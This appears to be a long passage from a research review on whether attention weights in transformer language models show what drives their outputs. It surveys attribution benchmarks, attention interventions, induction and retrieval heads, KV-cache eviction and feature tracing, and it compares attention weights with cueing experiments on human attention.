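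Weights multiplied by gradients did best among the flow methods on every dataset. On IMDB, gradients alone gave nearly all of the improvement. The lead over integrated gradients was large on IMDB but only 0.005 on Amazon and AG News, and on Yelp an older relevance method did best, with 0.443. All of these models were classifiers that read the whole text at once. The computation needed to solve for the flow rises steeply with text length.

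### Recent comparisons on language models

In the 2025 and 2026 evaluations, scores made only from attention weights usually do worse than methods that add gradients or relevance, but no method is best everywhere. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, compared both kinds on BERT classifiers and found attention-only scores notably weaker. Their best gradient-weighted score performed about as well as SHAP, an established method that estimates Shapley values by masking the input many times. By their algebra, that score is the gradient-weighted attention from BERT's classification token, averaged over heads and layers and rescaled. It needs one forward pass and one backward pass, and it doesn't trace paths through the layers.

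Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, returned to verb number with natural sentences and larger models. They explained the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural forms, and counted how often the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2-1B |
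|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 86.7% | 69.0% |
| LRP with fixed weights | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| Gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient × input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

The best method depends on the model, and Arras and colleagues say they do not yet understand why. Plain gradients, for example, matched the best method on BERT but were barely better than chance on Llama. A method chosen from results on BERT could therefore work poorly on a current language model. Arras and colleagues excluded rollout because earlier studies had found it inferior and because it isn't tied to a particular prediction.

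The test assumes that a model which picks the right verb form did so because of the subject. That is plausible, but in many natural sentences another noun has the same grammatical number and would lead to the same answer. An earlier benchmark also mislabeled some subjects, because it marked the first subject in each sentence even when the verb belonged to a different one. Arras and colleagues corrected the labels, which raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81 on a measure that rewards ranking the subject near the top.

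*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a flaw in another common test, which blanks out words at random with probabilities set by their scores. A method that gives everything a high score therefore keeps more of the text. On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept about 80 words, while most gradient methods kept about 20. As a result, random scores got 0.132 for preserving the model's output, while the gradient methods got at most 0.089.

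Huang and Chan corrected this by making every method keep the same expected share of the words. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five datasets. For preserving the output, raw attention from the last layer averaged 0.493 on one model and 0.461 on the other, compared with 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores and 0.505 and 0.467 for the best methods. So last-layer attention, which Abnar and Zuidema had found uninformative, did nearly as well on this measure as the best methods.

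It did much worse at finding words whose removal changes the output. Raw attention averaged 0.768 and 0.507 on that test, while random scores averaged 0.779 and 0.499. Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, came first with 0.919 and 0.520. It combines gradients with value vectors and with query-key scores, which it rescales without softmax to avoid very lopsided weights. Its lead on the first measure comes mostly from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, and its result on the second is only 0.021 above random. Because all these methods score so close to random, their ranking is not strong evidence that one is better than another.

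When a language model writes out its reasoning, the prompt can also affect the answer indirectly, through the reasoning steps. Measuring only the prompt's direct effect on the answer can miss words that mattered through those steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence along these indirect paths from one generated token to the next. The links can come from any attribution method, not just attention weights. With five such methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, adding the paths improved the scores in all 40 tests on two question-answering datasets, by 11% on average.

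## What do experiments on language models show when attention is changed or cut?

A large attention weight and a correct answer can occur together without one causing the other. A language model might put weight on a name because earlier layers have already produced that name as the answer, in which case it would give the same answer without the weight. The weights alone can't rule this out, so researchers change the attention inside the running model, keep the text the same and check whether the output changes. The 2019 experiments used small classifiers with one attention layer. In language models with hundreds of heads, researchers mostly bias attention, cut a link or disable a head.

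Biasing attention means adding a number δ to the scores of chosen tokens before the softmax. If those tokens had a share *p* of a head's weight, their new share is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{p\,e^{\delta} + 1 - p}$$

In "the cat slept", "the" had a weight of 0.090. Adding 2 to its score raises the weight to 0.422, the same as that of "cat". This change tests whether extra attention to a token affects the output.

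Cutting an attention link stops one position from receiving information directly from another, usually by setting the score between them to minus infinity. The softmax then redistributes the lost weight among the remaining positions in proportion to their existing weights, as *WISH* (2026) derives. For example, cutting the link from "slept" to "cat" leaves weights of 0.731 on "slept" and 0.269 on "the", so the experiment amplifies the contributions of these two tokens as well as removing that of "cat".

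Researchers disable an attention head by replacing its whole output with zeros or with its average output over many texts. Using the average is less likely to disrupt later layers. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) zeroes the output and leaves the attention weights unchanged, to avoid side effects from redistributing weight among tokens. Disabling a head tests whether the head matters, but not which of its input tokens mattered.

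Cutting an attention link also removes less information than it seems to. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked attention from the answer position to the question in models that combine images and text. With the question at the end of the prompt, accuracy fell from 0.588 to 0.532, partly limited by other positions that had attended to the question and could pass its content on. With the question at the start, the same cut made no difference, and the answer position relied on the image instead. The effect of cutting a link can therefore depend on the order of the prompt, even when the information in it is the same.

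Good experiments also need controls. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) studies heads that seem to connect a cultural identity with an item. It cuts the link to the associated identity, then compares the effect with that of cutting the link to an unrelated identity, and with that of making the original cut in random heads from the same layers.

### Pushing attention towards function words

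In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya published a direct test of biasing, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They started from the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks gather information from nearby words and pass it along the text. If so, more attention to these function tokens should help a model use earlier context. They added a bias of up to 2 to the attention score of every function token, in every head and layer, and ran four models on Wikipedia text of up to 512 tokens.

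| Model | Parameters | Random seeds | Effect of the bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 10 | None (at best +0.33) |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | 2 | None |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 5 | +2.82 at a distance of 15 tokens, −1.53 at 40, about zero overall |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 2 | Harmful (−5.03 at 10 tokens) |

Dangal and Shakya checked that the bias had moved attention. With a bias of 2, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT and 24% in Llama 3.2-1B. They conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's behavior and doesn't control it, and that function tokens matter because of the information in their hidden states.

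The null results are useful, but the study is too small for them to be strong evidence. It used only two seeds, and the harm to Llama 3.2-3B was largest with a bias of only 0.1, which multiplies a token's exponential by 1.1. Such a small change seems unlikely to do more damage than a bias of 2, so the result may well be noise. Dangal and Shakya call this result preliminary. They also checked the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90, where an attention sink might have absorbed the bias. They report effects as changes in "degradation", which they define for attention weights but not for this experiment.

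The size of the shift is also odd. Adding a bias of 2 to a token's attention score multiplies the score's exponential by 7.4. If all heads were alike, a rise in weight of only 16% to 24% would mean that function tokens already had about four-fifths of the weight. But the starting value for OPT, 0.0113, is the same as the study's average for all tokens five positions back. The check may therefore have averaged over every token at that distance, in which case function tokens gained more than the figures show.

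Another experiment tested whether models whose attention falls faster with distance are worse at retrieving facts. Each prompt contained four facts about invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. At 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84.0% of trials, Llama 3.2-1B in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10.0%. Between 5 and 80 tokens, attention fell by 82% in OPT, 90% in Llama and 92% in GPT-2, so the model that kept the most attention retrieved best. Three models are too few to establish a link, but this comparison is no evidence against one. Dangal and Shakya nevertheless say that the gap between OPT and Llama is the opposite of what attention would predict. Better evidence for their case is that OPT and Llama did better at longer distances, where average attention was lower, though changing the distance also changed the spacing of the facts.

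The bias experiment suggests that extra attention to a whole class of words isn't useful by itself. The bias favoured every comma and every "the" equally, whether or not they were useful to a head. Another reason may be the short value vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found for heavily weighted punctuation in BERT.

### Heat maps that survive tampering

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues intervened on the heat map itself in *LLMs Explain't*, a post-mortem from January 2026. They had originally set out to learn how language models represent abstraction, such as the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog". They extracted the weights of every head, drew the usual heat maps and treated the strongest links as possible relations between words.

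They then shuffled the tokens' initial vectors, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, but the attention maps still looked linguistically structured. They also compared hidden states with the tokens' initial vectors and found that the two were much less similar in direction by the middle layers. They conclude that researchers cannot treat links between late-layer positions as relations between words.

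The tampering tests are a good warning against trusting an attention map because it looks plausible. A map that still looks sensible after shuffling would have looked sensible whatever the model was doing. However, Abdelhalim and colleagues give almost no numbers for the attention experiments and no measure of how structured a map looks. They also did not test whether the tampering changed the model's answers. Their evidence about hidden states is too weak for their conclusion, because a vector can turn far from its starting direction and still identify the word it came from. Brunner and colleagues could still recover the original token from later hidden states.

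### Induction heads

The best evidence that attention weights show what a transformer is attending to comes from disabling heads that researchers had identified by their attention patterns. One example is the induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and reaches "Aunt" again, the head attends to "Sally", which makes "Sally" a likely next word.

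Researchers can find induction heads from the attention weights alone. They give the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and measure how much weight each head puts on the token after the earlier copy of the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that these heads drive in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve later predictions. It measured this ability by comparing the model's error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. Disabling induction heads in small models reduced the improvement between those two points.

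Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the claim in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used "in-context learning" in its more common sense, where a prompt gives ten worked examples of a task and the model completes an eleventh. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which researchers identify by their effect rather than their attention pattern. To score a head, they gave the model examples with shuffled answers, replaced the head's output with its average output on correct examples, and measured how much this restored the right answer.

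Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on the worked-example tasks. Disabling induction heads also reduced it somewhat, but some heads scored highly as both types. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads intact, disabling induction heads in models above a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as much as disabling random heads. On the older measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank with size.

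The induction pattern did predict a causal role, but a narrower one than researchers had assumed. It identified heads that help a model use earlier text in general, rather than those that help it learn a task from examples. The comparison favored the function-vector heads, because their definition involves an effect on similar tasks. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by scoring heads on one set of tasks and testing them on another.

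The choice of measure can even determine whether a head seems helpful or harmful. In the 2022 paper, disabling most other heads appeared to increase in-context learning, probably because the damaged model got worse at ordinary prediction and so the earlier text could improve its predictions more.

### Retrieval heads

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) described another type of head, which copies facts from long texts. In the standard test, the model must repeat a short sentence, the "needle", hidden in a long irrelevant document. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) defines a head as retrieving a token when the head puts its largest weight on a needle token and the model then writes that token. A head's retrieval score reflects how much of the needle it copies in this way.

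In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) used random strings as needles, so that models could not have memorised them. At each step, they ran the model normally, found the heads that were retrieving, disabled them and generated the token again. In Llama 3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, accuracy fell from 100% to zero as the number of disabled heads rose to 20. Disabling the same number of random heads, or of the heads with the best average scores, reduced accuracy much less.

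On average, 13 heads retrieved at each step, but 238 did so at some point. When the researchers disabled the active heads, several other heads with high average scores began retrieving, but not enough for the model to answer correctly. A head's attention pattern when the model answered therefore predicted its effect better than its usual behaviour did.

This is strong causal evidence, but it is partly circular because the definition selects heads whose top token matches what the model wrote. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) avoids that problem. It ranked heads in Qwen and Gemma models by their attention to the record the model needed next, then disabled the top ones on separate inputs. The results showed that these heads helped produce the next item.

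Lin and colleagues also tested whether the weights of these heads point to useful text. While a model answered questions that required combining several facts, they hid the context except for passages around the tokens that five heads attended to most. Llama 3.1-8B gave exactly the right answer 45.6% of the time with heads chosen at each step, 39.8% with a fixed set of retrieval heads and 27.2% with random heads. It scored 25.2% with no context, so the weights of random heads were almost useless for finding the evidence. For Llama 3.2-3B, however, the fixed set did better than heads chosen at each step, at 42.8% against 38.4%.

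### Biasing attention towards relevant tokens

Retrieval heads allow a better version of the biasing experiment. *DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averages the weights of 16 retrieval heads at each step, selects the tokens that hold most of this weight, and adds a bias to their scores in every head. This is the same operation as Dangal and Shakya's, but it favours tokens that appear relevant at that step rather than a fixed class of words.

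One of their tasks lists the edges of a graph and asks for a path, so the model has to keep finding the edge that starts where the last one ended. The others use long documents. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Tokens that receive the bias | Path-finding, 16,000 tokens | LongBench v2, 64,000 | InfBench multiple choice, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 43.4 | 61 |
| Chosen by retrieval heads at each step | 33 | 51.2 | 66 |
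| Chosen by random heads | 20 | 47.0 | 63 |
| Chosen by retrieval heads at the start only | 23 | 47.5 | 64 |

Moving attention towards the right tokens can therefore improve a model's answers. Random heads also produced a gain on LongBench v2, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on using special heads, perhaps because random heads also carry a weak signal about relevance. The method helped little on path-finding with 32,000 tokens, where Qwen3-8B's score rose only from 1 to 2.

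Ye and colleagues also show that a model can fail even when a head attends to the right place. As the path-finding prompts grew longer, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the retrieval heads still ranked the correct edge in the top 5%, but the weight on that edge fell sharply, about in line with accuracy. A heat map that scales its shading to the largest weight would hide this decline.

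Attempts to make models follow instructions by increasing attention to the instructions have had mixed results. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) compares three methods. PASTA selects certain heads and reduces their attention to everything except the instruction, SpotLight gives the instruction a minimum share of attention in all heads, and InstABoost adds a fixed bias toward the instruction in all heads. PASTA's recommended setting multiplies the other tokens' weights by 0.01 before rescaling, so an instruction with 10% of a head's weight would end up with 92%. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) found that PASTA at this setting made results worse on IFEval, a test of instruction following.

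*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) tried PASTA with three different selections of heads and found that the choice matters here too. Choosing heads by experiment can take over a million runs of the model, as it does when every head in Llama 3.1-8B is tested on 1,000 examples. The *Dynamic Rejection* study used far fewer examples to choose its heads, which may have contributed to its poor result.

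### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, turn the question around. They do not assume that attention weights show which parts of a text influenced an answer, but train a method to find out which heads' weights do. The method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient θ and scores a source (a token or sentence) by

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{h} \theta_h\, A_h(s)$$

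where *A_h(s)* is the weight that head *h* puts on the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer.

AT2 learns a coefficient for each attention head from 2,000 training examples. It hides a random half of each example's context, 32 times over, and records how the probability of the answer changes. It then chooses the coefficients that best predict these changes. Suppose one head puts a weight of 0.8 on the number a model reports and 0.1 on an irrelevant word, while another head does the reverse. Averaging the two heads gives both tokens a score of 0.45. If only the first head's weights predict the effect of hiding text, AT2 can give that head a coefficient of 1 and the other 0, so the tokens score 0.8 and 0.1.

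Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on new examples by removing the five highest-scoring sources and by predicting the effects of random removals. AT2 beat gradients and average attention throughout. It did about as well as methods that run many removals for every new answer, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. Keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved answers to questions with many distracting passages.

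This helps explain why Chlenski and colleagues found that average attention predicted almost nothing about the effects of deleting sentences. Averaging can hide useful information in individual heads. But the evidence that a head's weights are reliable comes from the removals, and the coefficients apply to only one model, so the 64,000 training runs have to be repeated for another. AT2 is also trained and tested on the same kind of removal. Its success shows that weights can predict the effect of removing text, but not how well they predict the effect of changing a word.

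### Discarding tokens to save memory

Engineers treat attention weights as a measure of importance when they use them to decide which stored keys and values to delete. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes how eviction methods score each token and keep only a fixed number of them. H2O scores tokens by the attention they have accumulated so far, and SnapKV by the attention they receive from the last few tokens of the prompt.

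Joshi and colleagues showed that a model can often do without the tokens with tiny weights at any one step. But they could choose which tokens to leave out again for every new token, whereas eviction is permanent, so past attention has to predict future attention. In *DySCO*, choosing the relevant tokens only at the start, by criteria similar to SnapKV's, lost most of the gain on path-finding, which suggests that the relevant tokens can change considerably as the model generates text.

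High weights are a less reliable guide. *Beyond Mean Attention* (2026) points out that the tokens with the highest average attention are often near-duplicates, so a small memory that keeps them fills up with copies and loses other evidence. Suppose two copies of a fact each have a weight of 0.4 and the value vector (1, 0), and a different fact has a weight of 0.2 and the vector (0, 1). The head's output is (0.8, 0.2). If the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, discarding one copy shifts the output by 0.19, while discarding the different fact shifts it by 0.28, even though that fact has half the weight.

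Newer methods therefore combine attention with other information. *SelKV* (2026) also uses the value vector. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) estimates how much deleting a token would change what the head adds to the hidden state. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) argues for comparing tokens across all heads in a layer, since contributions of the same size affect the layer's output equally, whichever head they come from. *ForesightKV* trains a small network to predict a token's long-term importance from its key, its value, and the recent and accumulated attention it has received.

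Dangal and Shakya warn, without testing it, that evicting tokens that have received little attention may discard some whose hidden states still matter. However, later positions can read a token's stored key and value only through attention, so if every later head gives the token almost no weight, the contents of its hidden state make almost no difference unless its value vector is extremely long. The risk is that a token that has received little attention so far will receive more later.

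### Where a head reads, why it reads there and what it moves

Even when a head has a proven effect, its attention weights only partly explain what it does, because they show where the head reads but not why it reads there or what information it moves. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed a way to find out both and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

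They first split each hidden state into features, directions that a separately trained network picks out and that researchers label by the texts in which they are active. A typical label is "name of an aunt or uncle". A head's score is a product of two hidden states, so it splits into a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{bias and error terms}$$

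Here *a_i* is the strength of feature *u_i* at the position that reads, *b_j* is the strength of feature *v_j* at the position it reads from, and *W_QK* combines the head's query and key matrices. The largest terms show why the head gave the position a high score. A similar calculation with the value and output matrices shows how much each head contributes to passing on a feature.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, some heads at the second "Aunt" attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from "Sally" only when calculating these heads' scores, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

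A heat map can also leave out which heads are attending. When asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, Haiku answers "Yes", and when the prompt says red, it answers "No". In both cases, heads at the color word attend to "banana", but they are different heads. One group attends when the color and the object match, and the information it passes on becomes a feature for plausible properties. The other attends when they clash, and its information becomes a feature for discordant statements. A map averaged over heads could show the same dark cell for both prompts.

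The researchers then changed the color features in these heads' queries from yellow to red. The heads that detect a match attended less to "banana", the heads that detect a mismatch attended more to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

This is much better evidence than a heat map, but it comes from a handful of prompts. The method explains the score at one position, but the weight also depends on the scores at every other position, and researchers have to search for those influences by hand. Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to a "correct answer" feature in a multiple-choice example, but could not fully trace how the model had identified the correct answer.

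Changing the "Sally" prediction also required intervening on 3% to 10% of heads, possibly because later heads take over when earlier ones stop attending. Holding the other heads' attention fixed reduced the number needed by more than half. Seeing no effect from disabling one head is therefore weak evidence that the head was not contributing.

### When a weight predicts an effect

The formula for deleting a token makes it possible to say more exactly what a weight leaves out. Let *g* be the gradient of the answer's score with respect to a head's output. If the rest of the model responds roughly in proportion to small changes, cutting the link to token *j* changes the answer's score by about

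$$\Delta y \approx \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\; g\cdot\big(\text{output} - f(x_j)\big)$$

*WISH* uses an approximation of this kind to estimate which heads matter for a word. The attention weight determines only the fraction. Within one head, ranking tokens by weight also ranks their effects correctly if the other factor is of similar size for each token, or if the weights differ by enough to offset differences in that factor. The ranking is more reliable for a retrieval head copying a needle, because most of the head's weight is on one token, whose value differs from the others and contains the information needed for the answer. It is less reliable when the context contains two copies of the same fact, because the head's output already resembles each copy.

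The gradient can differ so much between heads that comparing or averaging their weights is misleading without a test of which heads the answer depends on. That test should use inputs that were not used to choose the heads, and it should compare the chosen heads with random ones. The induction heads show that the result applies only to the behaviour tested. It also applies only to similar prompts, because moving the question can make a link irrelevant.

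The approximation also assumes that no other head compensates for the cut and no other position supplies the same information. When either happens, a link with a large weight can be one that the model used but whose removal would have little effect on the output.

Even in the best case, an attention weight does not show the direction of the effect, because the factor that multiplies it can be positive or negative. For example, attention to "banana" supports "Yes" in one group of Haiku's heads and "No" in the other.

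## Do attention weights measure priority as behavioural tests of attention do?

People who publish a heat map of attention weights may mean only that the model gave some of its input priority over the rest. Psychologists make similar claims about people, but they have no attention weights to look up, so they infer priority from performance. In *Neural Systems Control of Spatial Orienting*, Posner, Cohen and Rafal infer a shift of attention from a change in how efficiently people detect a target at one place compared with others. Greater efficiency can mean faster responses, more frequent detection of barely visible signals, or a change in the brain's electrical response to the target.

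### The cueing task

Posner, Snyder and Davidson (1980), in *Attention and the Detection of Signals*, asked twelve volunteers to press a key as soon as a letter appeared to the left or right of the point they were looking at. About a second earlier, an arrow or a plus sign appeared at that point as a cue. The letter appeared on the side the arrow pointed to 80% of the time (a valid cue) and on the other side the rest of the time (an invalid cue). After a plus sign, the letter was equally likely to appear on either side.

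| Cue | Average response time | Compared with neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Valid arrow | 249 ms | 17 ms faster |
| Plus sign (neutral) | 266 ms | |
| Invalid arrow | 297 ms | 31 ms slower |

The letters, the places and the key were the same in all three conditions, so the differences must come from how people used the cue. Compared with the neutral condition, attending to the right place sped up responses by 17 ms, and attending to the wrong one slowed them by 31 ms. With 80% of arrows valid, the average response time after an arrow was about 259 ms, so following the arrows made people only slightly faster overall.

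Some trials also cued which letter would appear, but this made almost no difference. People responded in 267 ms when that cue was right and 270 ms when it was wrong. The benefit therefore came from knowing where the letter would appear, not from advance information in general.

Posner and colleagues also checked whether people were moving their eyes or trading accuracy for speed at the cued place. In an earlier version of the task, people moved their eyes by more than a degree on fewer than 4% of trials, too few to explain the result. When people had to move a switch up or down according to where a square appeared, valid cues still made them faster, and errors did not differ significantly between conditions. But in a pilot study where people had to press a single key for digits and not for letters, they often pressed it by mistake when a letter appeared at the cued place.

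The effect also depends on people keeping up the effort. In another experiment, one of four lights was the most likely to come on throughout a block of trials, and people got no reminder before each trial. They responded more slowly to the unlikely lights but no faster to the likely one.

### From the effect to a mechanism

The 48 ms difference in response time between valid and invalid cues was measured, but it is an inference that a limited mental resource moved to one side of the screen and sped up processing there. Posner and colleagues acknowledge a rival explanation, that people might demand less evidence before responding at the place where they expect something.

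Hawkins (1990) tested the effects of location cues using faint flashes of light, and measured people's ability to tell a flash from no flash separately from their readiness to report one. Cues improved that ability in all three experiments and changed readiness to report under some conditions. However, the results did not settle whether the cue strengthened the signal from the cued place or caused that signal to be processed first.

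A cue can also help an observer without improving how well they see. Suppose an observer checks eight places for a faint target, and each empty place has a 5% chance of looking like one. The chance of at least one false alarm is 34%. If a cue narrows the search to two places, that chance drops to 10%. Rosenholtz's *Visual Attention in Crisis* cites a 1993 visual search study in which an ideal observer with unlimited capacity accounted for the whole benefit of cues in this way.

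That explanation does not cover every case. *Orienting of attention* (Posner, 2014) describes an experiment by Marisa Carrasco in which people had to pick out a region of texture. Attention improved their performance at the edge of vision but worsened it at the centre, where they already saw finer detail than the task needed. Neither a readiness to respond nor better knowledge of where to look should worsen performance.

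Many theories explain cueing with a priority map, a brain representation of space in which some locations are more active than others. According to *Selection history*, the map combines what stands out in the scene with what the person is trying to do, and attention goes to the most active location. Posner's work includes an example of both influences. A box on one side of the screen brightened, but the target was four times as likely to appear somewhere else. For the first 200 ms, people responded faster to targets at the brightened box, and after that they responded faster to targets at the more likely location.

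*Dissociations between spatial-attentional processes within parietal cortex* defines the priority map as a representation of "attentional weights". Despite the shared term, researchers have to infer these weights from behaviour and brain activity, whereas they can read a transformer's weights directly. One test a brain region must pass to count as a priority map, listed in *The distinct role of human PIT in attention control*, is that its activity predicts where attention is, whatever kind of stimulus is there.

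Few sets of attention weights would pass a test like that. The weight on an attention sink depends largely on the token's position or type, and is little evidence of whether the model is using that token. Retrieval heads come closer to passing, since they find the needle even when it is a random string. But a priority map is supposed to be a single map that combines all the influences, whereas each attention head has its own weights. Averaging the weights across heads produces a single map, but this isn't evidence that the model uses one.

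### Is attention a sound construct?

If psychologists can't agree on what attention is, their tests of it may be a poor standard for judging a transformer. Rosenholtz, who banned the word "attention" from her laboratory for a year, argues that research on visual attention is in crisis and that some of its standard methods may have been measuring something other than attention.

Part of Rosenholtz's case is that two common tests of attention give conflicting answers. In visual search, people look for a target among other items, and a slow search is supposed to mean that telling the target from the others requires attention. In a dual task, people make a judgement at the edge of vision while doing another task at the centre. If the judgement needs attention, the central task should make it harder. But some judgements are hard in search and easy in dual tasks, and others are the reverse. She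 explains this by saying that clutter blurs what people see at the edge of vision, and that search displays are usually more cluttered than dual-task displays. On this account, both tests mainly measure the limits of peripheral vision.

She also repeats a complaint that the reasoning is circular, because researchers see faster responses at a cued place, conclude that attention was there, and then explain the faster responses by attention. She still lists findings that need something like attention to explain them, and she suggests that the underlying limit is on how complex a task people can carry out.

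Most of the psychologists who replied in 2025 rejected the word "crisis". Posner (2025), in *Building attention on a firm foundation*, argues that the field has a solid empirical basis that can accommodate her findings on visual search. Kristjánsson and Chetverikov (2025), in *Attention is doing just fine! Just don’t take it too seriously*, think attention has worked well as a loose concept and that insisting on one definition can mislead researchers. The concept seems loose even among specialists. In *Terms of debate*, Liesefeld, Lamy and colleagues (2024) describe how 21 specialists tried to agree on definitions for research on visual distraction and found that how each of them used the central terms depended heavily on which theory they held.

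Another reply treats attention as an outcome. People can see and act on only a limited amount at once, and on this view "attention" names the selective behaviour that results from these limits together, not a gate in the brain that causes it.

This last view fits the cueing task well, because the task measures an outcome. All sides can accept that people respond faster where they expect the target. They disagree about what produces the 48 ms effect and whether the same thing produces similar effects across many tasks. Behavioural tests can therefore still serve as a standard, as long as attention weights are compared with the effect and not with a theory about its cause. On the outcome view, an attention weight could at most be one of the causes of attention.

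### Weights and cueing effects compared

| | Attention weight | Cueing effect |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers observe | A number inside one head | The speed or accuracy of a response |
| Link to performance | Needs a separate experiment | Built into the measure |
| Cost to what is not selected | A smaller share of that head's mixture | Slower or less accurate responses |
| Agreement with other measures | Varies with the head, the model and the measure | Good within cueing, worse across other tests |

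The two look most alike in the row about costs. *From Cognition to Computation* (Zhao, Xu and Gao, 2024) counts softmax as a kind of selection, because giving more weight to one token leaves less for the rest. But this reduction is arithmetic inside one head, and it hurts performance only if the model needed a token that lost weight and no other head supplies it.

People seem to face a stricter limit. Posner and colleagues told volunteers which of four lights in a row was most likely to come on (65%) and which was second most likely (25%). When the two were neighbours, people responded about equally fast to both. When another light lay between them, people responded to the second most likely light about as slowly as to the lights that came on only 5% of the time. The researchers concluded that people could not attend to two separate places at once, although in two follow-up experiments the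 difference between neighbouring and separated lights was not statistically significant. A transformer layer does not have this limit, because one head can put 0.9 of its weight on the first word of a page while another puts 0.9 on the last.

Zhao and colleagues go further, claiming that transformers lack the capacity limits that make attention necessary in people, since they can process a whole input in parallel with enough computing power. This claim seems too strong for long texts, where more tokens share a fixed total of weight. In Ye and colleagues' path-finding task, accuracy fell along with the weight on the correct edge.

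Different measures agree well on the effects of cueing. Cues change response times, the detection of faint signals and the brain's responses. Luck (1994) found that cueing strengthened brain responses to attended stimuli and weakened responses to unattended ones. These changes appeared in different components of the brain's response, so the benefit and the cost may have separate causes. The conflict between search and dual tasks shows that the agreement doesn't extend to every measure of attention psychologists have used.

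With attention weights, agreement depends on which heads a researcher counts, and the weights alone don't show which heads those should be.

### What would a cueing experiment on a model look like?

An attention weight can be compared to a change in the firing rates of neurons. When a monkey attends to a place, the neurons that respond to that place typically fire 20% to 30% faster, according to Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*. Like a weight, that increase is an internal signal that may affect which information reaches later stages. It is evidence about a mechanism, and researchers still have to show that the mechanism affects behaviour.

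Neural signs of attention don't always match behaviour. Rosenholtz describes experiments that disabled the superior colliculus, a structure deep in the brain that helps to control attention, in monkeys. The monkeys then behaved as if their attention was impaired, but neurons in the cortex still responded more strongly to the attended stimulus. Someone who had recorded only from those neurons would have concluded that attention was working normally. Judging what a transformer is attending to from a heat map of its attention weights carries the same risk.

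The counterpart of a cueing effect is a change in the model's output when an experimenter favours a token or cuts it off. Favouring a token is closer to cueing, because a cue changes only what a person gives priority to and leaves the whole display visible. Deleting a token is more like covering part of the screen. If people fail to report a covered letter, that shows they needed to see it, but not that they had been giving it priority. Cutting a single attention link falls in between, because the token remains available through other heads and positions.

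Ye and colleagues compared a model's scores with and without a bias towards relevant tokens, which is close to comparing valid and neutral cues. To measure how much an invalid cue lowers performance as well, an experimenter would have to bias the model towards tokens known to be wrong.

Adding a bias to the scores differs from giving a cue in that it acts directly on the mechanism. A volunteer sees an arrow and interprets it before shifting attention. A bias is more like the stimulation in an experiment that Lindsay describes. Researchers stimulated the frontal eye fields, an area that controls eye movements, with a current too weak to move the eyes, and this had effects similar to those of attention.

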